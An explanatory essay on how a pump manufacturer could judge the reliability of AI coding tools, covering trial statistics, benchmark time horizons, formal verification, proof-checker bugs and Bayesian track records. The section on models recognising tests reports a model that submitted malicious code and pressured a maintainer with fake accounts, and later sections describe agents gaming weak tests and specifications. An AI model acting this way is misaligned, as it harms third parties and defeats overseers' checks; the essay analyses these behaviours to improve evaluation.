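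Both papers concern finished products, whose failure rates are measured per hour. A tool's failure rate is measured per output, so the billion-hour target doesn't apply directly. The pump manufacturer also has few past tasks to test a tool on. If its engineers have changed the overpressure code forty times in ten years, and the tool repeats all forty changes perfectly, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 7 per cent. At four changes a year, the tool could still make a faulty change every three or four years, and each would go into every pump the company then built. Engineers could invent more tasks, but the sample would then represent the tasks they invent rather than those that arise in practice.

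An AI tool can produce thousands of outputs overnight, but the company usually has too few real tasks to give it and too few people to mark the results. A script can mark changes to display labels, so the company can run several thousand trials of them, enough to show an error rate as low as 0.1 per cent. That isn't feasible for overpressure code, so the case for using the tool there has to rest mainly on something other than trials.

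### Using a score to decide which outputs pass

If testing shows that a tool fails on 2 per cent of display changes, the company may still be able to pick out a group of those changes that is safer than the rest. It could score each change from things a computer can measure, such as the number of lines altered, whether the existing tests pass and whether a second run of the tool produces the same change. Changes that score above a threshold would take effect, and the rest would go to an engineer.

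A score like this counts as evidence only once the company has calibrated it. Engineers grade a random sample of changes, and the company uses the results to set a threshold that lets it put an upper bound on the failure rate among changes that pass. Tan adapts this method, *calibrated acceptance*, to engineering from a branch of machine learning in which a program may decline to answer.

The limit has to apply to the accepted outputs. A rule that restricted the share of all outputs that are both faulty and accepted would be easy to satisfy, since a gate that accepts nothing meets it perfectly. For the same reason, the company has to report *coverage*, the share of outputs that the gate accepts. Suppose that engineers mark 500 display changes and find 10 of them faulty. Three possible thresholds might perform like this:

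| Threshold | Changes accepted | Faulty among them | Coverage | Failure rate supported among accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 450 | 4 | 90% | 2.0% |
| Middle | 300 | 0 | 60% | 1.0% |
| Strict | 25 | 0 | 5% | 11% |

Without the coverage column, a vendor could advertise the strict gate as having let no faults through. But that gate would save reviewers almost no work, and 25 clean changes are weak evidence. The middle threshold is more useful because it reduces the changes reviewers must check from 500 to 200, and those 200 include all 10 faults.

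Each figure in the last column assumes that the company fixed the threshold before it saw these results. If it tries fifty thresholds and keeps one that happens to let no faults through, the bound is too low. The simplest protection is to choose the threshold on one sample and check it on another. Coverage is also an estimate, and 300 accepted changes out of 500 supports a figure of at least 56 per cent. If the company wants 95 per cent confidence in both claims together, it can allow each a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, which raises the middle threshold's failure bound from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Low coverage also makes calibration more work, because engineers have to mark about 500 changes to get 299 accepted ones at 60 per cent coverage.

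Calibrated acceptance depends on the same assumptions as ordinary trials. It holds for one version of the tool and one recurring kind of task, and Tan rules it out for one-off decisions. It does not show whether any individual change is correct, and it counts a misspelt label the same as a missing alarm. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can make the same mistake. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated. A company can still include agreement in the score if it calibrates the result against marked examples.

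The statistics are sound, but engineers have little experience with the method. Tan illustrates it with a hypothetical case, AI-written summaries of inspection records, and the paper's real case study, a wing-spar analysis, does not use it. Display changes would be a sensible place to try it, if the company makes enough of them to supply the sample.

### Time horizons

A customer choosing between tools usually has only published scores to go on. The best known come from METR, which records how long skilled professionals take to complete software tasks, then has AI agents attempt each task several times. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which, according to the curve, it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November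 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

This is striking progress, but a horizon of 27 hours means that the model would fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It does not mean that someone can leave the model alone for a day. Shorter tasks are not necessarily safe to hand over either. One of the measure's creators warned in a January note on its limitations that some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating, particularly where reliability is critical and errors are hard to check (METR, 2026).

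The same curve cannot give a reliable 99 per cent horizon, because nobody fitted it to data at that end. If the curve puts the 80 per cent horizon at a fifth of the 50 per cent one, its mathematical form puts the 99 per cent horizon at about a two-hundredth, so a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours would imply a 99 per cent horizon of eight minutes. According to METR, measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, the same number the zero-failure bound gives. Errors in the tasks and their marking would also have to affect far fewer than 1 per cent of them. If faulty tasks limited the best possible score to 98 per cent, every model's 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

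Shorter tasks may not help as much as the curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A company that splits half-hour jobs into five-minute ones to reduce mistakes may therefore gain very little, at least on software tasks like these. They also found that 29 per cent of the tasks had no valid human timings, so METR used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, estimates the effect of uncertain timings. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling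 time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The trend is therefore better established than any single model's horizon, but the pump manufacturer is choosing a single model and has to rely on the less certain figure.

The kind of task matters more than any of this. METR found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models had poor vision. So a tool that writes good code for the operator display may still fail to notice that a warning covers the pressure reading. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the November results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Success on tasks with checkable answers is therefore poor evidence about open-ended work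 such as hazard analysis.

The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons at 80 per cent success with figures from inside two AI companies, and finds the benchmark horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores from a different index. But the direction of the gap is believable, since METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and reports that agents did worse on messier ones.

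### Code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks count a change as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests, which is a weaker standard than most teams use. A change can pass while duplicating an existing function, ignoring the project's conventions or making the next change harder, because none of these affects what the program does today. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

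METR looked at this more directly in a March 2026 note, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses real issues from open-source projects. Maintainers of some of those projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and would have refused roughly half of them. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, as a human contributor could, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models can do. The scoring still has a weakness, because the tests check only what their writers thought to test.

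How much the gap matters to the pump manufacturer depends on the task. An untidy test script that works is a small nuisance, but untidy overpressure code is a hazard even if it behaves correctly today, because an engineer may later misunderstand it and break it. The company should therefore define what makes an output faulty before it starts counting failures. If it would send a change back at review, it should mark that change as a failure in the trials.

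### One success or success every time

Benchmark scores usually give the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 short questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, wording or layout but need the same skill, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family four times each without a mistake in the sixteen answers.

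The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure of whole families. Small differences between models also grew on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 per cent on single attempts and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. On whole families they scored 63 and 92 per cent, a gap of 29.4 points. A company that compared only their single-attempt scores might well choose the cheaper model.

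In a test campaign, a new variant of a question reveals far more than a repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on single attempts and got 97.5 per cent of questions right four times out of four. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91 per cent. The model nearly always got a given question right every time or wrong every time, so repeats revealed little. Among the top twelve models, in 61 to 85 per cent of the families of four related questions with any failure, the model failed one question and answered the other three correctly on every run. Kelly and colleagues conclude that failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. A tool that handles one wording of a request may therefore still fail on the next.

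These percentages are not failure rates for easy work in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong. The models also answered each question in a single exchange, without the search and code tools that engineering agents use. Individual human raters, working without aids, answered 90.8 per cent of the final set's original questions correctly. The pump manufacturer can learn most from the kind of error the models made. Misreadings of images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. A tool that checks screenshots of the operator display therefore needs to be tested on screenshots, however well it scores on code.

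### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a tool behaves in trials as it will in use. A compiler can't distinguish the two, but some AI models may be able to, and their written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a situation looks like an evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a test, trials without failures show only how it behaves under test, and running more of them does not show how it will behave in use.

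During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm followed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

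Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because the model involved was wrong about what was real. Good behaviour is harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than the zero-failure formula implies, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much weaker.

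Whether a tool recognizes a test probably matters little for ordinary mistakes, such as confusing bar with kilopascals, which it would presumably make either way. Recognition matters more for an agent's actions, such as deleting files, working around a restriction or sending commands to the bench controller. The pump manufacturer can make its trials less obvious by taking tasks from the ordinary queue and running them in the usual folders with the usual instructions. It can't make them identical to real work, because a bench where an agent can safely open the wrong valve is not connected to a pump under pressure. The company should keep requiring an engineer's approval for commands that could open that valve, however well the agent performed in trials.

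## What checking each output shows

The pump manufacturer could never run enough trials to show that a tool is safe to use on the overpressure code. A check works on one output at a time, so it doesn't need a large sample. If the check is good enough, the tool's failure rate may no longer matter.

Changes to display labels are the simplest case, since a short script can check them against the approved list. A tool that got nine labels in ten wrong would waste computer time, but the script would reject every wrong one. The number of faulty outputs that take effect, *N* × *f* × (1 − *c*), is zero when the catch rate *c* is 1, whatever the failure rate *f*.

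The same reasoning gives a general argument for letting an unreliable tool work autonomously:

1. Engineers have written the requirement as a specification that a computer can check.
2. The check has *soundness*, meaning that it never accepts an output that violates the specification.
3. Nothing takes effect without passing the check.
4. The tool can affect nothing except through the outputs that the check examines.
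5. Therefore every output that takes effect meets the requirement, however unreliable the tool is, and nobody has to examine each one.

Tan states the central step formally. If a check is sound, any output it accepts meets the specification, regardless of how reliable the output's source is. A sound check may still reject good outputs. This adds time because the work then goes to the fallback, but it does not cause bad outputs to be accepted.

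The argument is incomplete because its premises show that outputs meet the specification, while its conclusion is about the requirement. The company also needs *fidelity*, which is how well the written specification captures what is really required.

### A specification for the overpressure stop

Suppose the pump has to stop before high pressure damages its casing, and the engineers have put the limit at 16 bar. Let *p*(*t*) be the pressure reading at time *t* and *m*(*t*) the command to the motor. One of the engineers writes:

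for every *t*, if *p*(*t*) > 16, then *m*(*t*′) = off for some *t*′ ≥ *t*.

A computer could prove that a program meets this formula, but the formula sets no time limit. A program that waits ten minutes before stopping the motor would also meet it, and by then the casing may have burst. The obvious fixes to the formula leave other gaps.

| Specification | A program that meets it and is still wrong |
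|---|---|
| The motor goes off at some time after the reading passes 16 bar | Waits ten minutes |
| The motor goes off within 200 milliseconds | Stops the motor for an instant, then restarts it at full pressure |
| The motor goes off within 200 milliseconds and stays off until an operator resets it | Never lets the motor start |
| As above, and the motor runs when an operator starts it with the reading at or below 16 bar | Keeps pumping because the sensor has stuck at 4 bar |

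A flawless proof checker would accept every program in the right-hand column as meeting the specification beside it. Proof can show that a program meets its specification, or that a check soundly enforces one, but it can't show that 200 milliseconds is soon enough. That depends on how fast the pressure climbs when a valve slams shut and how much the casing can stand, which engineers have to calculate, test and judge. Tan makes an exception for requirements that are already formal, such as a published data format, where the requirement can itself be the specification. For other requirements, a manager's signature on the specification records approval but doesn't prove that the specification matches the requirement.

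The stuck sensor in the last row is a slightly different problem. According to Tan, Zave and Jackson argued in 1997 that a specification satisfies the requirements only in combination with knowledge of the domain. Here the engineers assume that the reading follows the real pressure and that an "off" command cuts the power. A proof about the program can't establish either assumption, so each needs its own evidence.

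AI agents have already met specifications that lack a time limit by writing very slow programs. *P³* (2026), which describes a method for writing programs together with their proofs, reports that two of its benchmarks, Verina and AlgoVeri, set no explicit limit on running time. Agents sometimes met their specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially with input size, which makes them useless in a controller.

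### How often specifications are wrong

One could object that the argument just moves the risk from the code to the specification, and there is good evidence that specifications are often wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper's AI agents flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications as arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. The functions were short and self-contained, much simpler than a pump controller.

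When an AI model writes both a program and its specification, the specification can be nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of 1,640 programs, but about 95 per cent of the accepted ones had no *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of a program's result. The verifier therefore had no general statement of what those programs should do to check them against. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. The likely reason is that the example in the model's instructions also lacked a postcondition, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. Most of the programs did work, and 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but a user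 could learn almost nothing about that from the word "verified".

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which requires every proof to refer to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11 and 15 per cent of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, although errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could account for some of them. Even correct programs often had specifications that would have accepted a wrong program. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41 per cent) passed further checks, including whether the postcondition rejects wrong answers.

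The order in which the specification and the code are written also matters. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models wrote specifications for programs containing errors, about a quarter of the programs received one that was both valid and consistent with the requirement. When a faulty program passed verification, the model had more often treated the code's mistake as intended than written a specification that was merely too weak. The pump manufacturer should therefore settle the specification for the overpressure stop before the tool writes any code.

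Still, a specification is usually much shorter than the code, and engineers can review it once and use it for every later change. They can also test it by checking that it rules out programs known to be wrong. In one example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), a model wrote a specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. The verifier accepted it, but would also have accepted an empty specification. The researchers then made 33 slightly altered versions of the function and counted how many failed verification. The model's specification scored 0.36, an exact one 0.94 and the empty one 0.09. Ordinary tests also help. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), some programs passed verification until the researchers added test assertions, which exposed weak or missing postconditions.

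For the overpressure stop, the four bad programs in the table would make a good first test of the specification. If the specification accepts any of them, it isn't ready. An engineer has to think of the bad programs, so this tests the specification only against mistakes someone has imagined.

### Whether the check is sound

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it even though it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's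 developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post about proof software on his blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson writes that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares the second checker to a spare car towed behind the first, which then breaks down too. De Moura replies that fooling both programs took two distinct bugs. When an AI specialised in cybersecurity later found more mistakes in the kernel, the second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs that someone had relied on, so Paulson's point partly stands, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

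A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker included with Lean that has a machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts is consistent. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. It doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche relies on, so the developers also supply a version written in Rust. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

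Few engineering checks come close to this standard. The label script has not been proved sound. The evidence for its soundness is that it is short, an engineer other than its author can read it, and it has stopped every bad label it has been given. This evidence is probably enough for a script that checks labels.

Proofs about code also depend on a translation. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) prove properties of Rust programs by first translating them into Lean, so each proof is strictly about the translation. To check that the translation behaves like the original, they run both on the same inputs and keep only programs whose outputs match. For the pump, the company also needs the usual evidence about its compiler.

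### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best recent case of accepting work without trusting its producer comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the Lean community certified it the next afternoon.

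*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) lists four findings. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. The code compiled, as dozens of people independently reported. Two separate comparison tools found that the theorem it proved was exactly that formal statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. None of these findings depends on how good Claude is at mathematics. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof did not add an axiom that assumed its conclusion.

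Claude also wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under close human supervision, so the same family of models produced both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of its checkers. This overlap is less of a concern because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, and nanoda, which Claude did not write, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

People had to read and understand only the formal statement. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof appeared. The AI therefore could not pick an easier statement, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted this one.

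Checking that a Lean statement means what it is supposed to mean isn't always easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but if a mistake made a statement too easy, Lean would still accept a proof of it. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. Another company's AI has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

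The overpressure stop falls somewhere in between. Its specification might fill a page, which engineers can read in an afternoon. But perhaps only three engineers and a customer have thought hard about what this pump should do at 16 bar, whereas mathematicians have agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means for more than a century.

### Keeping the tool behind the check

The argument also holds only if nothing can take effect without passing the check. In many coding assistants, the agent decides when to run one. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO. Developers can run its checks directly because, they argue, "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". This is not enough for autonomous use, because a developer can forget to run the check. The pump manufacturer should run it in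 the release system, where a change that has not passed cannot enter the shipping version and the tool has no permission to alter the rules.

The tool must not be able to edit the specification either. An agent that can't prove a theorem may weaken it, leave a gap in the proof or add a convenient axiom. Ganguly and colleagues block all three. They freeze the theorem statement before the proving agent sees it, and they use a separate program to check the finished file instead of relying on the agent's own report of success.

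The assumption that the tool can affect things only through the outputs being checked is harder to secure. An agent that runs commands while it works violates this assumption, so the company has to confine the agent to a copy of the system. Even checking can be risky, because compiling a Lean file can run code inside it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean, the author first put them in a sandbox in case the code deleted files. The people who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an inert export of it for a similar reason.

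An approved output can also do things that its specification doesn't cover. New overpressure code might meet every clause about the motor but use so much memory that the display freezes. The company can add a clause about memory, but then it faces the problem of fidelity again.

### How often AI produces code with a proof

A sound check rejects any output that doesn't meet its specification, so a low success rate makes a tool inefficient rather than dangerous. Success rates still determine whether the approach is practical, and they have risen quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave standard models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Manual inspection of a sample found a few specifications that allowed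 trivial solutions, so some of those successes may mean little.

The same study reported the widely repeated figure of 96 per cent on an older Dafny benchmark, up from 68 per cent a year before. The 96 per cent figure counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model reached about 89 per cent.

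Progress in Lean has been faster. The original CLEVER study solved one of its 161 problems from start to finish. By May 2026 the agents that Sosso and colleagues tested were solving up to 96.2 per cent of the problems whose premises were sound. In October, Ganguly and colleagues settled all 189 tasks in Verina, proving each statement either true or false. They then built harder tasks from real Rust programs and proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000 statements, allowing half an hour for each. Some of the rest may have been unprovable, because the researchers had asked for false statements as well as true ones.

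Nearly all of these are small, self-contained programs. The harder tasks from Ganguly and colleagues exclude programs that keep state between calls, which an overpressure stop must do to record that it has tripped. The results make it plausible that a current tool could prove a well-specified stop function, but the company would have to try it.

### Weaker checks

Most engineering work will have no formal proof for some time, so companies rely on other checks. The table lists these checks roughly in order of how much evidence a pass provides.

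| Check | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The specification holds for every input it covers | Fidelity, the checker, the translation to machine code |
| Exhaustive comparison with a reference | The output matches the reference on every possible input | Mistakes in the reference |
| Static analysis | The code has none of the listed mistakes, if the analyser is sound; otherwise, no known pattern turned up | Whether the code does the right thing |
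| Test suite | The code gives the expected results on the inputs tried | Every other input |
| Review by another AI | A second model reported no fault | Whether there is one |

The order of these checks is not strict. Comparing a program with a reference version on every possible input is impractical for most programs. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second. But a small stop function might depend only on a 12-bit pressure reading, whether the motor is on, and a counter from 0 to 200 milliseconds. That makes about 1.6 million cases, which a computer can run in seconds. If an engineer has written the reference version separately, this comparison is better evidence than a proof against a poor specification, though it would still miss a limit that is wrong in both versions.

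Some static analysers are sound for a narrow class of mistake, such as dividing by zero, so a clean result proves that the code has no mistakes of that kind. Others only search for suspicious patterns. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored AI-written functions with pattern checkers based on automotive coding rules, and the models' C code scored better than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had already shipped. They attribute this to how the checkers score code, not to better code. The models' instructions also included those rules.

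Test suites have the opposite weakness. They examine what the program does, but only in the cases someone thought to test. Of the Dafny programs that Vempaty and colleagues reproduced, 92.6 per cent passed the benchmark's standard tests and 77.4 per cent passed a more thorough set for the same problems. About one program in seven therefore passed the standard tests but failed the more thorough ones, and a company with only the standard tests would have counted those programs as good.

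### Review by another AI

A second model can review the first one's work at little cost, but how much the review helps depends on how often the two models miss the same faults. If each model misses 10 per cent of faults, independently of the other, both will miss only 1 per cent. If the reviewer misses half of the faults that the first model missed, both will miss 5 per cent.

AI models make many of the same mistakes. In the study of more than 350 models that Tan cites, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Buying a more capable model to review outputs, or one from a rival vendor, may therefore add less independence than a company expects.

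The way a change is described also sways AI reviewers, according to work by Mitropoulos and colleagues (2026) that Zinovyeva and colleagues cite. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the reviewer got past it in every case tested. *AfterVibe* (2026) mentions a benchmark on which running a specification against examples caught errors that AI judges missed.

On the other hand, AI agents found the 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER that its developers had overlooked. A reported fault usually comes with a reason or counterexample that someone can confirm, but a report of no faults leaves nothing to confirm. The pump manufacturer can therefore sensibly use an AI reviewer to find problems in display changes and send those changes back. It shouldn't release a change because the reviewer found no faults unless it has measured the reviewer's catch rate. It should preferably measure this with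 faults the coding tool has actually made, because a reviewer may spot invented faults more easily than mistakes it is prone to itself.

### When the tool works towards the check

A catch rate measured on single submissions can overstate the protection a check gives if the tool can retry. Suppose the tests stop 90 per cent of faulty changes, and the tool keeps submitting new faulty versions until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a faulty version gets through within ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Retries don't increase this risk with a sound check, because it never accepts a bad output.

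Any tool that revises its work until a test passes will tend to find the test's gaps, even if it isn't deceitful. But some models do take shortcuts. Bursuc and colleagues screened every submission for ways of bypassing the proof, including tricks they had seen models use during the experiments. They also withheld the unit tests that came with some tasks, because the models could easily have written programs just to pass them. The problem can also start in training, before a customer buys the tool. Ganguly and colleagues note that when developers use tests as rewards, agents may learn to exploit the test harness instead of writing the intended program.

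So far, models seem to exploit weak specifications and tests more readily than bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026), the engineer who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. That may change as models get better at finding such bugs.

For display changes, the company will have tests but no proof, so it can hide some tests from the tool and limit the number of attempts. After a third failure, for example, the job would go to an engineer along with the rejected versions. The engineer should compare these versions to check whether the tool has special-cased the failing input, which makes the test pass without fixing the display.

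## What a track record shows

A year after installing the tool, the pump manufacturer has the results of the tool's work on the company's own jobs, which is evidence no vendor could have supplied. Its engineers may say that the tool has been fine. To turn that impression into an estimate, they need to know how many outputs the tool produced, which version produced them, what kinds of task they were for, and whether anyone would have noticed a bad one.

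Suppose the log lists 500 changes to the operator display, all made by one version of the tool with the same settings. In 450 of them the tool moved or reworded something, and in the other 50 it altered the logic behind an alarm. An engineer tested every change on a bench display and found two faulty. Without the total number of changes, a reader couldn't tell whether the tool had failed twice in 500 changes or twice in 50. If both faults were in alarm changes, the tool failed on 4 per cent of those and none of the others, a difference hidden by the overall average of 0.4 per cent.

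Vendors tend to offer weaker evidence. They may report that a million developers use a tool, but this doesn't show how many outputs it produced or how many failed, and few of those developers write pump displays. A product sold for five years may contain a model released last month. An absence of complaints is weak evidence if nobody looked for failures. New overpressure code may run for 10,000 hours without a complaint, but if the pressure never passed 16 bar in that time, nobody has yet seen whether the code stops the pump.

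Safety standards call this kind of evidence "proven in use" and restrict it heavily. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence for a system only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the past operation. The standard is less strict about development tools, and successful use in similar applications can count. For such evidence to count under ISO 26262, a tool must likewise have been used before for the same purpose in comparable cases, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*.

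### From past uses to the next ones

Bayesian inference gives a way to calculate what a record implies about future use. The company starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before it looks at the record, and then gives more weight to the rates that fit the record well. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If the tool has then completed *n* uses without a failure, the probability that the next *m* are also free of failure is

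(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 1,000 clean uses, the chance that the next 1,000 will be clean is 1,001/2,001, or about 50 per cent, the same chance that Littlewood and Strigini gave a program. The chance for the next 100 is 91 per cent, and for the next use 99.9 per cent. A record can therefore justify strong confidence about tomorrow's use but very little about use over the next few years.

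The same method works when there have been failures. With *k* failures in *n* uses, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The two faulty display changes in 500 give an average of 3/502, or about 0.6 per cent, and a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below about 1.25 per cent. If both faults were among the 50 alarm changes, the estimate for alarm changes alone is 3/52, or nearly 6 per cent.

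The uniform prior starts by giving a 99 per cent probability to failure rates above 1 per cent, so it is less neutral than it looks. Other priors lead to very different forecasts from the same 1,000 failure-free uses.

| Belief before seeing the record | Chance that the next 1,000 uses are clean |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally likely | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that favours rates near 0 and 100% | 71% |
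| An even chance that the tool never fails; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 99.95% |

The strong result in the last row should worry anyone who relies on such calculations, because it comes largely from assuming that a tool with any flaw probably fails very often. Few people would notice this assumption. A tool like that would almost certainly have failed within 1,000 uses, so the clean record seems to rule out flaws altogether, even though the tool could still have a flaw that shows up once in 1,100 uses.

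### Taking the worst case

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Bev Littlewood, Xingyu Zhao and others, many of them at City, University of London, developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to address this problem. An assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

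In the last row of the table, the company might be able to defend the even chance that the tool never fails but have no grounds for the rest. Let *y* be the probability that a flawed tool gets through 1,000 uses without failing. The chance that the next 1,000 are clean is then

(0.5 + 0.5*y*²) / (0.5 + 0.5*y*).

This has a minimum of 83 per cent when *y* is about 0.41, which corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 1,100. At that rate, a flawed tool would have had a fair chance of surviving so far but would be likely to fail soon. The same stated belief therefore supports 83 per cent confidence, and the other 17 points came from an assumption that nobody had justified.

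In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to support 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. In 2013, that driver had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A classical calculation by the research organisation RAND, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles. The conservative method needs 69 million if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10 per cent confident of this.

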